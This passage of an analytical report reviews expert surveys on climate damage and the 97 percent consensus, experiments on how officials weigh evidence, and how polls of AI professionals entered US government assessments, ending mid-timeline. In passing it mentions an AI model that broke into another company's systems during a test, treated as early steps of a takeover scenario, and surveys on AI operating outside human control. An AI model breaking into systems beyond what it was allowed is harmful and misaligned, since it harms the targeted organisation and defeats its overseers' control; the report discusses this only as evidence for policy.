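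Nordhaus also used the survey to test how sensitive an earlier version of DICE was to its assumptions. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, found that for this test he had dropped the three highest and three lowest answers before averaging. Statisticians often do this to keep a few odd answers from dominating, but here it removed the natural scientists' view entirely, because all of them were among the high outliers. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' estimates into DICE, the resulting carbon tax was about six times the original.

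Someone also seems to have miscopied the survey's main result. *climate change economics stupidity* (2019), a blog that collects posts by the economist Steve Keen, points out that the data behind the 2013 version of DICE gave the survey's estimate as a 4.8 percent loss of GDP. The average loss in the survey was 3.6 percent. The average answer to a different question, about the chance of losing a quarter or more of GDP, was 4.8 percent, so someone may have entered that probability as a loss.

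### Whether Nordhaus chose the wrong people

Keen argues that the survey should have excluded economists who specialised in other subjects. He contrasts it with a 2008 study of climate tipping points by Lenton and colleagues, who sent a questionnaire to 193 scientists, received 52 replies and encouraged respondents to stay within their own fields.

That rule works for a question about one ice sheet, but the economic cost of warming spans several fields. A glaciologist may know how fast the sea will rise but not how cheaply a port city can adapt, and the reverse may be true of an economist, so Nordhaus had reason to invite both. He also reported the split between disciplines, and in his article's abstract he called the range of estimates "enormous".

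His choice of people was therefore reasonable for showing that experts disagreed, although three natural scientists are too few to represent a discipline. Reducing the answers to one number was the more serious mistake, and Morgan advises against it when experts disagree this deeply. Roughgarden and Schneider also combined the answers, because the separate groups were so small, but they showed each group's results too.

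The survey still comes up in political arguments. In 2023 Willer, the director of a conservation group, cited it in testimony to Oregon legislators and attached Keen's article as evidence of problems with climate economics.

### What larger samples changed

Howard and Sylvan replaced the handpicked panel with a list of everyone they could find who had published an article on climate change since 1994 in any of 32 leading economics and environmental economics journals. They invited 1,103 people and received 365 completed surveys, a response rate of 33 percent. Their question about damage used Nordhaus's scenario of 3°C of warming by 2090.

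| Question about 3°C of warming by 2090 | Nordhaus, 1994 | Howard and Sylvan, 2015 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of GDP, average | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Loss of GDP, median | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Chance of losing at least 25% of GDP, average | 4.8% | 22% |
| Chance of losing at least 25% of GDP, median | 0.5% | 10% |

The broader sample gave much higher estimates, but the change in sampling may not be the reason. Two decades of climate research separated the surveys, and the questions may also have differed. Howard and Sylvan asked respondents to include non-market harm, such as the loss of species, and they describe Nordhaus's question as covering market losses only. Roughgarden and Schneider, however, say that Nordhaus's respondents considered both kinds.

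The new list had its own bias, since it covered only economists who had chosen to write about climate change. That may be why even those who published in general economics journals expected an average loss of 7.1 percent, far above the 0.4 percent that Nordhaus's eight economists had given.

Making the list longer had little further effect on the estimated loss. For *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan 2021), the same team added journals on economic development, invited 2,169 economists and received 738 responses. The respondents estimated that a similar amount of warming would reduce GDP by about 5 percent, close to the earlier median.

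Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, surveyed natural scientists as well. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018) describes a search that found about 50,000 publications on climate change from the previous ten years. He kept the most cited tenth in each field and emailed 6,833 of their authors. About 1,000 responded, but only 9 percent of those contacted gave usable answers.

The disciplines' estimates were much closer in this sample. Economists expected climate change to reduce GDP in 2066 by 8.6 percent on average, and climate scientists expected 12.1 percent. The scenarios differ from Nordhaus's, but the scientists' figure is almost the same as that of his three natural scientists, and the economists' figure is about 20 times that of his eight economists. Economists who write highly cited work on climate evidently see the problem more as climate scientists do.

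The definition of an expert still had a large effect on Pindyck's results. The answers of his full sample implied a social cost of carbon of $200 or more. When he counted only people who were fairly confident in their answers and removed more of the extreme answers, the figure fell to around $80. Pindyck leaves the choice open and says that it depends partly on how one judges expertise. Both figures were well above the government's estimate of about $40, so either one supported the conclusion that the official number was too low.

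On some questions, hand-picking experts makes no visible difference to the result. Howard and Sylvan describe a 2001 survey by the economist Martin Weitzman about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future costs and benefits. About 2,160 economists answered, and their average was roughly 4 percent, the same as the average for a subgroup of 50 eminent economists. Prominence apparently had little to do with economists' opinions on this question.

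None of these surveys can show what the damage will be. In 2017, the US National Academies advised the government on updating the social cost of carbon. They recommended expert elicitation for long-run forecasts of the economy and emissions but cautioned against using it for damages. The Environmental Protection Agency largely followed that advice in 2023, when it raised its central estimate to $190. Its growth and emissions forecasts drew on elicitation, while its damage estimates came from published research. *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* also reached a higher figure, by combining 1,823 published estimates from 147 studies with a survey of those studies' authors. The published estimates averaged $132 after extreme values were removed.

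### Panels of physical scientists

Researchers who study the climate itself have also surveyed small panels of experts, often chosen by searching the literature and asking specialists to suggest others. In 1995 Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. One question was about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Most of the best guesses were between 2 and 4°C, but one expert was confident that the answer was below 1°C.

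Morgan and Keith showed the 16 answers side by side. Averaging them would have hidden the dissenter, and choosing the panel by counting nominations might have excluded that person, because few colleagues shared the view. Organisers who use peer nomination but want the full range of opinion therefore also have to look for respected people with unpopular views.

Even in a good interview, an expert may be unable to express a belief as a probability. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) tested whether climate scientists' beliefs about a well-studied quantity behaved like ordinary probabilities. For a significant minority they didn't, so a single percentage would misdescribe what those scientists thought.

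In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published an elicitation on how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea levels. They consulted 22 specialists at two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain, and gave more weight to the estimates of those who did better on test questions.

Each expert's weight depends on how well they estimate quantities whose true values the organisers know. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, with a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between the low and the high. On 20 such questions, about 18 true values should fall inside a good judge's ranges. If only eight do, the expert is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because a very wide range nearly always contains the true value but gives little information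 about it.

This weighting favours demonstrated judgment over reputation, which peer nomination can't do. It also selects experts a second time, since a few panel members may end up with most of the influence. Experts who are good at estimating known facts about ice may not be as good at predicting its behaviour in 2100. The weighting produces a combined range of estimates without requiring the experts to agree. Curry (2015), in *Structured expert judgment*, quotes Willy Aspinall, an organiser of the ice-sheet study, as warning that imposed agreement promotes "confusion between consensus and certainty".

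| Warming by 2100 | Rise from ice sheets, median | Rise from ice sheets, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

After adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers, Bamber and colleagues found a 5 percent chance that seas would rise by more than about 2.4 metres by 2100 in the hotter scenario.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used these results in its sixth assessment in 2021 but didn't base its main projection on them. For very high emissions, the main projection was a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, based on processes that scientists could model with at least medium confidence. A separate, wider projection, labelled low confidence, combined the elicitation with a model of collapsing ice cliffs. On that basis, the IPCC told governments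 that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres. Someone planning a seawall could therefore use the experts' warning without mistaking it for the main projection.

Nordhaus was less careful with the tipping-point study by Lenton and colleagues. Keen quotes his manual for DICE, which says that leaving out sharp thresholds was "consistent with the survey". But Lenton and colleagues had warned that smooth projections might give society "a false sense of security", and concluded that Arctic summer sea ice could pass its tipping point with less than 2°C of warming. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), which Lenton co-wrote, makes the same complaint about misrepresenting the science. The experts in the tipping-point study were well chosen, but Nordhaus still drew a conclusion from it that its organisers rejected.

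### The studies behind the 97 percent figure

The best-known finding in this field is that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. It rests mainly on three studies, each of which used a different method.

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009) emailed 10,257 Earth scientists and received 3,146 answers. They asked whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, and 82 percent of respondents said yes. The 97 percent figure comes from the 77 climate scientists who answered that question and had published mostly on climate change in recent years, 75 of whom said yes. *The Consensus on the Consensus*, a fuller report of the survey, also gives results for meteorologists and for researchers less active in the field.

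Counting only specialists makes sense if the aim is to learn what specialists think, although critics objected that 77 people out of more than 3,000 is a suspiciously small group. Non-response also can't easily explain the result. If specialists were in fact evenly split, those who would say yes must have been more than 37 times as likely to respond as those who would say no. A better objection is that even someone who thought humans had caused only a third of the warming could reasonably have answered yes.

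William Anderegg and colleagues (2010) studied climate researchers' views without surveying them. They listed 1,372 researchers who had contributed to an IPCC report or signed public statements for or against its main conclusions, and counted their climate publications. Of the 200 who had published most, 97.5 percent were in the group that accepted human-caused warming. They assumed that people who worked on the IPCC report agreed with it, and they left out scientists who had neither contributed to the report nor signed a statement.

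John Cook and colleagues (2013) counted papers instead of people. Volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 articles on global warming or climate change. Two thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause, 32.6 percent endorsed human-caused warming, and 1 percent rejected it or called it uncertain. The study's 97 percent figure is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position.

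Critics correctly replied that only a third of the abstracts had endorsed the claim that humans are causing global warming, but leaving the cause out of an abstract isn't the same as rejecting the claim. A paper on how a warmer sea affects cod has no reason to discuss why the sea is warming. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers, though only 14 percent replied. Those who did classified 64 percent of their papers as taking a position, and 97 percent of those papers endorsed the claim.

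Stronger criticisms were that the volunteers came from a website that campaigns against climate scepticism and that only 64 abstracts explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the warming. The economist Richard Tol also argued that the ratings contained many errors, but he still calculated an overwhelming consensus of about 91 percent.

### Why the consensus held up

The exact figure of 97 percent does not hold across surveys. In a 2012 survey by Bart Verheggen and colleagues, 84 percent of respondents with an opinion agreed that greenhouse gases had caused more than half of recent warming, and the share rose to 89 percent among those with more than ten climate papers. *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers* (Lichter 2008) reported that just over eight in ten American climate scientists said human activity contributed to warming. But none of these results suggests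 that specialists are close to evenly divided.

| Study | What produced the 97% | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman | 77 specialists who answered a questionnaire | Sceptics may have ignored the email |
| Anderegg and colleagues | The 200 most published of 1,372 listed researchers | Contributors to a report may not accept all of it |
| Cook and colleagues | About 4,000 abstracts that took a position | Volunteers may have read their own views into the text |

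This agreement is valuable because the studies could go wrong in different ways. Cook's volunteers could still read papers by a sceptic who ignored a questionnaire, and a biased volunteer couldn't change how someone answered Doran and Zimmerman. For all three studies to be badly wrong, several unrelated errors would have to skew the results in the same direction by about the same amount.

The three studies may share a flaw, since each gives more weight to people who publish in journals. If editors rejected sceptical papers, all three would overstate the consensus. Surveys of wider groups partly guard against this. In 2014, for example, the Pew Research Center found that 87 percent of members of a large American scientific society thought climate change was mostly due to human activity.

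Physical evidence offers better protection against unrepresentative surveys of climate scientists, because anyone who distrusts the surveys can examine the measurements instead. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. The chemical make-up of the carbon added to the atmosphere shows that much of it came from fossil fuels.

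*Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, a document in the files of a Montana legislative council, presents a 2003 online survey that recruited climate scientists through a journal notice and mailing lists. The survey required a password, which also circulated on a mailing list for climate sceptics, so nobody could be sure who had answered. According to the document, however, the password ensured that only scientists in related fields had access.

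### Which of these conditions hold for AI risk

The climate consensus is about the cause of past warming, which is what Doran and Zimmerman asked about. The chance of an AI catastrophe is a forecast, so it is more like Nordhaus's question about future damage. Climate specialists still disagree widely about that damage after decades of measurement. The social cost of carbon implied by individual answers to Pindyck's survey ranged from less than $100 to more than $1,000.

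Surveys that recruited AI specialists in different ways show that concern about catastrophe isn't confined to a fringe. At least a quarter of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more in both the AI Impacts survey, which used publication lists, and IST's, which used professional networks. But the surveys defined catastrophe differently, and neither result is close to a consensus on how large the risk is.

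The AI surveys are also less independent of one another than the three climate studies. All of them ask people for their opinions, so they share problems such as vague questions and guesses in round numbers. Some, such as IST's survey and LEAP, also share staff. A count of published papers, like Cook's, would be useful too, although most technical papers on AI probably take no position on catastrophe.

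Physical evidence exists for narrower claims. Investigators can confirm from computer logs that a model broke into another company's systems, and researchers can run a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory. Specialists could reach a climate-style consensus on whether AI systems sometimes do things their developers didn't intend, because outsiders can check the records. But researchers have no comparable way to measure, from those incidents, the probability that AI will kill millions of people. For that probability, governments would do better to copy the IPCC's treatment of the ice-sheet panel and publish the experts' range separately, with a low-confidence label.

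## What studies of officials show about their use of expert opinion

The low-confidence label that the IPCC put on its ice-sheet projection helps only if officials take it into account. Economists and political scientists have tested whether officials notice how researchers produced a finding. They randomly assign officials to see different evidence, or different descriptions of the same evidence, and compare what each group then believes or does.

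### When a finding changes a decision

The sociologist Carol Weiss, who studied what governments do with social research, argued that "use" covers several different things. Use is instrumental if a finding changes a decision, as when a defence ministry reads a survey of its analysts and funds a testing laboratory it would otherwise have rejected. It is conceptual if the finding changes how officials think about a problem without settling any decision. It is symbolic if the decision came first and the finding only helps to defend it. The Senate witness used Lugar's survey symbolically by citing it in support of an office that already existed.

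A citation in a government document could reflect any of these kinds of use. An experiment can isolate instrumental use by comparing the decisions of officials who saw the finding with the decisions of those who did not.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. One to two years later, 32 percent of the municipalities in the uninvited group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Since 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, the gain among everyone invited was roughly four points.

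Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and not politically sensitive. They concede that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, might have worked just as well. A poll showing that officials worry about AI rarely comes with an action that one reader can take alone at almost no cost, so officials would probably make less instrumental use of it.

### Whether officials notice sample size and uncertainty

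In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, to guess how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their own municipality. The officials then each received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could bid some of them to learn the result of a real study. Before bidding, they knew only where the study took place and how many people took part.

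The officials bid 45 tickets on average, worth about $36. They bid only about 9 percent more for the two large studies, which had 1,420 and 4,667 participants, than for the two small ones, which had 130 and 123.

After seeing a study's result, the average official moved their estimate about a third of the way from their original guess toward it. Officials moved further for large studies than for small ones, but the difference was much smaller than it should have been. If w is the fraction of the way an official moves, then under standard assumptions the ratio w/(1 − w) should rise in proportion to the sample size. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, but the ratio was only 1.8 times as high. An official who moved 20 percent of the way toward the Jamaican result should have moved 73 percent of the way toward the Colombian one. At the rate Hjort and colleagues measured,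 the official would have moved only 31 percent of the way.

This calculation assumes that the studies differed only in size. The large ones also found smaller effects, and officials may have reacted to that. Still, the gap is wide, even though the officials were shown the sample sizes. Few officials are likely to work out unprompted that a referral survey of 111 people, with a design effect of 4, is about as precise as a random sample of 28.

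Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked at uncertainty more directly. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were development-agency staff and researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw two hypothetical results, and then did so again. Some participants saw results with narrow confidence intervals and others saw wide ones.

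Participants paid less attention to the width of the intervals than an ideal reasoner would. In a simulation based on their answers, someone who had read six studies would be 95 percent sure that the effect lay within a range 2.2 percentage points wide, when the evidence justified a range of 3.2. This neglect was statistically significant in only one of the three main regressions. Vivalt and Coville detected no difference in bias between policymakers and researchers, but they had few policymakers in their sample and may have missed one.

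Uncertainty had a clearer effect when participants divided a small amount of real money. Those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less of it to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research. Apparently, people can dislike uncertain evidence and act on that dislike even when their stated beliefs hardly reflect it.

Participants also gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. Officials who did the same would discount a poll that reported high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. But Hjort and colleagues looked for this habit among Brazilian officials and didn't find it.

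Vivalt and Coville also tested 877 online workers, who were not officials. The workers offered more for a result with a 99 percent confidence interval than for the same result with a 95 percent one, apparently because the higher percentage sounded better. They judged precision more sensibly when they saw a sample size instead. If officials are similar, "about as precise as a random sample of 28 people" would be a better warning than "a margin of error of 19 points".

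### Whether officials notice how researchers chose the sample

The most relevant study, *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?*, reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians treated convenience samples, imprecise estimates and purely correlational evidence as less informative, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence did.

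An official may therefore know that a convenience sample is poor, say so when asked, and still be persuaded by a striking number from it.

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, found a similar pattern among 1,713 employees of American cities and counties. Each participant saw pairs of hypothetical programme evaluations and said which programme, if any, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the evaluations.

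| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| From no effect to a large effect | +28 points |
| From unfavourable to favourable politics | +8.9 points |
| From high to low cost | +5.7 points |
| From statistically insignificant to significant | +4.2 points |
| From 20 participants to 5,000 | +3.2 points |
| From a focus group to a randomised experiment | +2.2 points (not significant) |

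Increasing the sample 250-fold mattered about a third as much as having a friendlier council or a more enthusiastic department. Participants also rated programmes with large effects as better researched, even when the description of the research was the same. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. It suggests that a poll in which 87 percent of respondents agree would look more careful than one in which 40 percent agree, even if the same team had asked the same people.

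Large effects also received over 10 points more support when described as a percentage change. A rise from 10 to 15 percent, for example, sounds bigger as "50 percent higher" than as "five points higher".

Spohn and colleagues' sample may be unrepresentative. They emailed 227,721 people, and 0.7 percent responded. About 72 percent of the respondents were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Random assignment allows fair comparisons between descriptions among the respondents, but it can't show how the other 99.3 percent would have chosen. People who volunteer for a survey about evidence probably care more about research methods than their colleagues do, though, so officials in general may be even less sensitive to method than the respondents were.

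One experiment seems to show otherwise. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe showing 232 local elected officials in the United States either strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. But the two kinds of evidence differed in many ways at once. On cash assistance, the strong message drew on scholarly reviews of American programmes, and the weak one cited a local news story about a single programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Officials can evidently tell a body of research from an anecdote, but it is much harder to tell apart two polls that have similar percentages and recruited respondents differently.

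Training may increase politicians' demand for evidence. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) reports a trial with 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The politicians signed up for a two-hour course without knowing its exact subject, and the trial randomly assigned them to a class on using evidence or one on citizens' assemblies. The class on evidence improved their statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it. Pereira and Zelizer registered the trial 18 months after it ended, so the registration does little to guard against selective reporting.

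### Telling people what experts think

All these experiments used evaluations of programmes, whereas a survey of AI professionals reports opinions. Most research on how people react to expert opinion concerns the public and climate change. A 27-country study by Većkalov and colleagues (2024) found that a message about the scientific consensus corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree much more than it changed their own beliefs or worry about climate change.

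Officials may react more strongly, since their decisions affect other people and they have some reason to get the facts right. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave American state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. Some of the findings suited Republicans and others Democrats. Policymakers moved towards the experts' conclusions whether or not these suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced the published results almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* That rules out errors of calculation, but it doesn't show that a new group of officials would respond the same way.

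Danish politicians, by contrast, relied more on their prior attitudes when given more evidence, according to Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. An experiment on about 1,000 Danish citizens had roughly the same result. The findings on politicians may differ from Lee's because Lee gave policymakers a conclusion experts had already reached, while the Danish politicians had to interpret the information themselves, which leaves more room for wishful thinking.

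If that is the reason, a poll of AI professionals falls somewhere in between. "Forty percent of national security professionals see at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe" is worded like a conclusion, but an official can take it as a warning because 40 percent see that much risk, or as reassurance because the other 60 percent do not.

The subject of a message may also affect how people respond to it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 members of the public. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They were looking for ways to mobilise voters, so their result is a poor guide to how officials respond, since some officials have the job of planning for catastrophes.

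### Who delivers the finding

Officials respond strongly to who recommends a programme and where the evidence for it comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between hypothetical school programmes. They were willing to accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country. Most real programmes have an effect smaller than 5.4 points, so a local expert's recommendation could outweigh a typical programme's entire effect.

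Personal contact seems to help as well. In *When policymakers follow informed expertise*, Grossmann interviews the political scientist Adam Zelizer, who briefed state legislators on pending bills and found that the briefings affected which bills the legislators sponsored. A 2014 review by Kathryn Oliver and colleagues of 145 studies found that good relationships between researchers and policymakers were among the most common aids to using research. The most often reported barriers were poor access to relevant research and research that arrived too late.

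A sender's politics can affect how policymakers respond even to a message that isn't political. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues had think tanks and newspapers of opposite leanings, and a research institution with no obvious leaning, tell local policymakers about the same cost-effective policy. Adoption was 65 percent higher when the sender shared the policymaker's ideology, which would raise an adoption rate of 10 percent, for example, to 16.5 percent.

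Politicians also choose which evidence to look at. In *The Politics of Evidence Selection*, Austrian candidates could click on evidence that cutting benefits reduces immigration or on evidence that it increases poverty among immigrants. Candidates of the far-right Freedom Party mostly picked what suited their party, while centrist candidates chose more evenly. A survey on AI risk may therefore reach many readers who already agree with it and want something to quote, which can lead to symbolic use.

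In a non-experimental study, Alexander Furnas and colleagues (2025) traced the research cited in documents from US congressional committees and think tanks. Committees under Democratic control were more likely to cite science than those under Republican control. Citations record real behaviour rather than hypothetical choices, but we can't tell from them whether the science changed anyone's mind.

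### What to expect from a referral sample

David Cash and colleagues (2003) studied how environmental research reaches decision-makers. They argued that information is more likely to influence action if its users find it relevant, credible and legitimate. Information is relevant if it bears on a choice the users face, credible if they think the evidence is sound, and legitimate if they believe its producers were unbiased and treated opposing views fairly. They also warned that an effort to improve one of these qualities can damage another.

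Officials should find a referral sample of other officials relevant because the respondents have the same kind of job as they do, and some may treat the respondents as local experts. However, IST's 111 respondents mostly appear anonymously in aggregate results, while the policymakers in the choice experiment were weighing a recommendation about a specific programme. The advantage is therefore probably smaller for a poll than the experiment's 5.4 points suggest. It should also be smaller abroad, if officials elsewhere prefer evidence from their own country.

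The experiments suggest that weak sampling damages a survey's credibility with officials less than it should. Officials might trust the survey a little less on learning that its organisers recruited through their own networks. Their trust would probably fall least for the most dramatic results, such as the finding that 87 percent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of AI operating outside human control.

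How legitimate a survey seems depends on who is reading it. The Future of Life Institute, which supports IST, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. An official who favours the ban may trust the survey more because of that support, while one who opposes it may suspect that the organisers sought out worried people. García-Hombrados and colleagues found a large effect of ideology for a policy that neither side had reason to dislike, so the effect could be larger for AI regulation. It could also fail to show up in an average, if gains among allies cancel out losses among opponents.

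Referral could therefore make a survey both more persuasive and less representative. Colleagues who trust the organisers recruit people they trust, and a reader from the same circle may recognise names in the acknowledgements and not ask who is missing.

### An experiment on disclosure

None of the experiments above compared officials' reactions to a referral survey with and without a note on how its respondents were recruited. Such a note might make officials discount the result. It might have no effect, like most details of method in Spohn and colleagues' study, or it might raise trust, because organisers who admit a weakness can seem more honest.

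A test could use IST's published results, so that nobody has to invent data. Officials would first say how strictly they think governments should regulate AI. A computer would then assign each of them to read one of four short briefings:

| Group | Content of the briefing |
|---|---|
| Comparison | An unrelated subject, such as road maintenance |
| Result only | One result, with the number of respondents and their jobs |
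| Disclosure | The same, plus a sentence saying that the organisers recruited through their networks and asked participants to suggest others |
| Disclosure with an example | The same, plus an estimate of how far the result could fall if people with that view were twice as willing to answer |

In the three groups that read about the survey, half of the officials would see the result on loss of control (87 percent agreed) and half would see the result on catastrophe (40 percent agreed). In the last group, the example would show that the true share might be just over three quarters for the first result, or only a quarter for the second. The researchers could check whether disclosure matters less for the 87 percent result. They could also name the Future of Life Institute and its position in a random half of these briefings, to see whether supporters and opponents of regulation react differently.

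Afterwards, all the officials would estimate the share of national security professionals who hold the view, which would show whether they understood the limits of the sample. They would also give their own estimate of the risk, which would show whether they took the poll as evidence about AI itself. To measure use, the researchers could offer them a real choice, such as a follow-up briefing on AI risk or one on another subject, and look months later for citations in their public documents.

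The experiment would need about 390 people per group, nearly 1,600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point effect of disclosure, assuming the officials' estimates of the share have a standard deviation of 25 points. Spohn and colleagues recruited slightly more people than that. Detecting a fall from 30 to 25 percent in requests for a briefing would take about 1,250 people per group. Testing whether disclosure affects supporters and opponents of regulation differently would take roughly four times as many people as testing for an overall effect of the same size.

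Numbers like these are realistic for local and state officials, but not for the people IST surveyed. If IST repeated its survey and showed about 110 respondents a result from another referral survey, including the disclosure for only half of them, it could reliably detect only effects of about 13 points or more. The experiment could show whether disclosure makes national security officials largely dismiss a poll, but not whether it makes them slightly more careful.

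## Where polls of AI professionals have entered government decisions

Outside experiments, most of the evidence on how officials use surveys comes from documents. A document can show that an official knew about a survey, and its date can rule out some explanations, but it rarely shows what the official would have done without the survey. Individual cases can show how governments have used AI surveys, but not how often.

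### How an assessment for Homeland Security used AI surveys

In 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. The department gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, an American research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the resulting report, covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. The report doesn't necessarily represent the department's opinion.

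The AI chapter cites four sets of expert estimates:

| People who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers, 2016 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| 296 AI researchers, 2019 | Similar | 2% |
| 559 AI researchers, 2022 | Same as in 2016 | 5% |
| 80 participants in another study, 32 with expertise in AI | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | 5% |

The 2016 and 2022 figures come from AI Impacts, and the 2019 figure from Zhang and colleagues. Willis and colleagues give the number of answers but no response rates. The 296 answers in Zhang's survey came from about 11 percent of the authors contacted. The assessment does mention that many participants in the last study had a background in studying existential risk.

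It also makes a suitably modest claim for the surveys, calling them "a window into how the AI community views AI risk". The same group asked the same question in 2016 and 2022, so the matching results show that opinion was stable. They don't show that it was accurate, though a reader could easily take them as confirmation that 5 percent is about right.

Congress also asked about a different period, the next 30 years, while the three surveys of researchers asked about the long run. If a respondent who answered 5 percent was thinking of the next century and considered every year equally risky, their estimate for the next 30 years would be about 1.5 percent.

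### Why RAND did not rely on the percentages

The assessment's summary gives no probability for an AI catastrophe. One reason Willis and colleagues offer for not centring the assessment on probabilities is that the evidence about several of the risks is too thin for them to have much confidence in an estimate from any source. They considered structured elicitation, which nuclear regulators use, but thought it would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks.

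The second reason is that the six risks come from very different processes, so ranking them by probability would be misleading. The assessment uses the geological record to put the annual chance of a supervolcano eruption at 0.0067 percent, or about 0.2 percent over 30 years. The 1.5 percent for AI comes from round numbers that researchers entered in a survey. Comparing the two figures directly would make AI look about seven times as likely to cause a disaster.

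The summary describes likelihood and evidence in words instead, with numbers where the team thought them useful:

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour raises the likelihood, while science could reduce the severity | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
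| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely, over 4°C less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |

The treatment of AI and nuclear war is somewhat inconsistent. For nuclear war, the summary gives a range of estimates too wide to guide anyone, though it at least shows readers how much the estimates differ. For AI, no estimates appear until the ninth chapter, and those are single figures of 2 or 5 percent, which make the researchers seem to agree far more than they did. Showing the spread of individual answers would have been better in both cases.

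The assessment still contains opinion, even without relying on surveys. Willis and colleagues write that there is "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity within 30 years, and that fears of such a catastrophe remain thought exercises. They also call an environmental catastrophe caused by the use of AI about as likely as one caused by people, "which seems high as it is". These are also judgments of likelihood, and the project team list has only two people for the AI chapter. But they explain their reasoning, so readers can dispute it, which they can't do with an anonymous estimate of 5 percent. Some of that reasoning is now out of date. By the summer of 2026, an AI model had broken into another company's systems during a test, so at least the early steps of a takeover scenario were no longer only thought exercises.

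The surveys don't appear to have changed any conclusion. Willis and colleagues say the surveys highlight the need for more research, but the thin evidence described elsewhere in the assessment would have justified that recommendation anyway. The assessment recommends planning for a risk once there is adequate evidence about it, and it doesn't count the surveys as adequate. This is conceptual use at most, since the surveys helped describe the problem but didn't determine what the government should do.

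In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter had a clearer influence than the surveys on Willis and colleagues, who cite it in explaining why many people favour a pause and whose summary lists a pause among the ways to reduce the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. It may have been more useful to them because it proposed something a government could do, while the surveys only gave a number.

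### A ban that came before the survey

In IST's survey of national security professionals, 96 percent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, the survey's most lopsided result. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee backed almost the same rule. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

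Someone who saw the two side by side might conclude that lawmakers had listened to the professionals. The dates rule this out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Members of both parties in Congress seek a similar ban |
| February and March 2026 | The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clash over limits on military use |
| 30 April | IST's survey opens |
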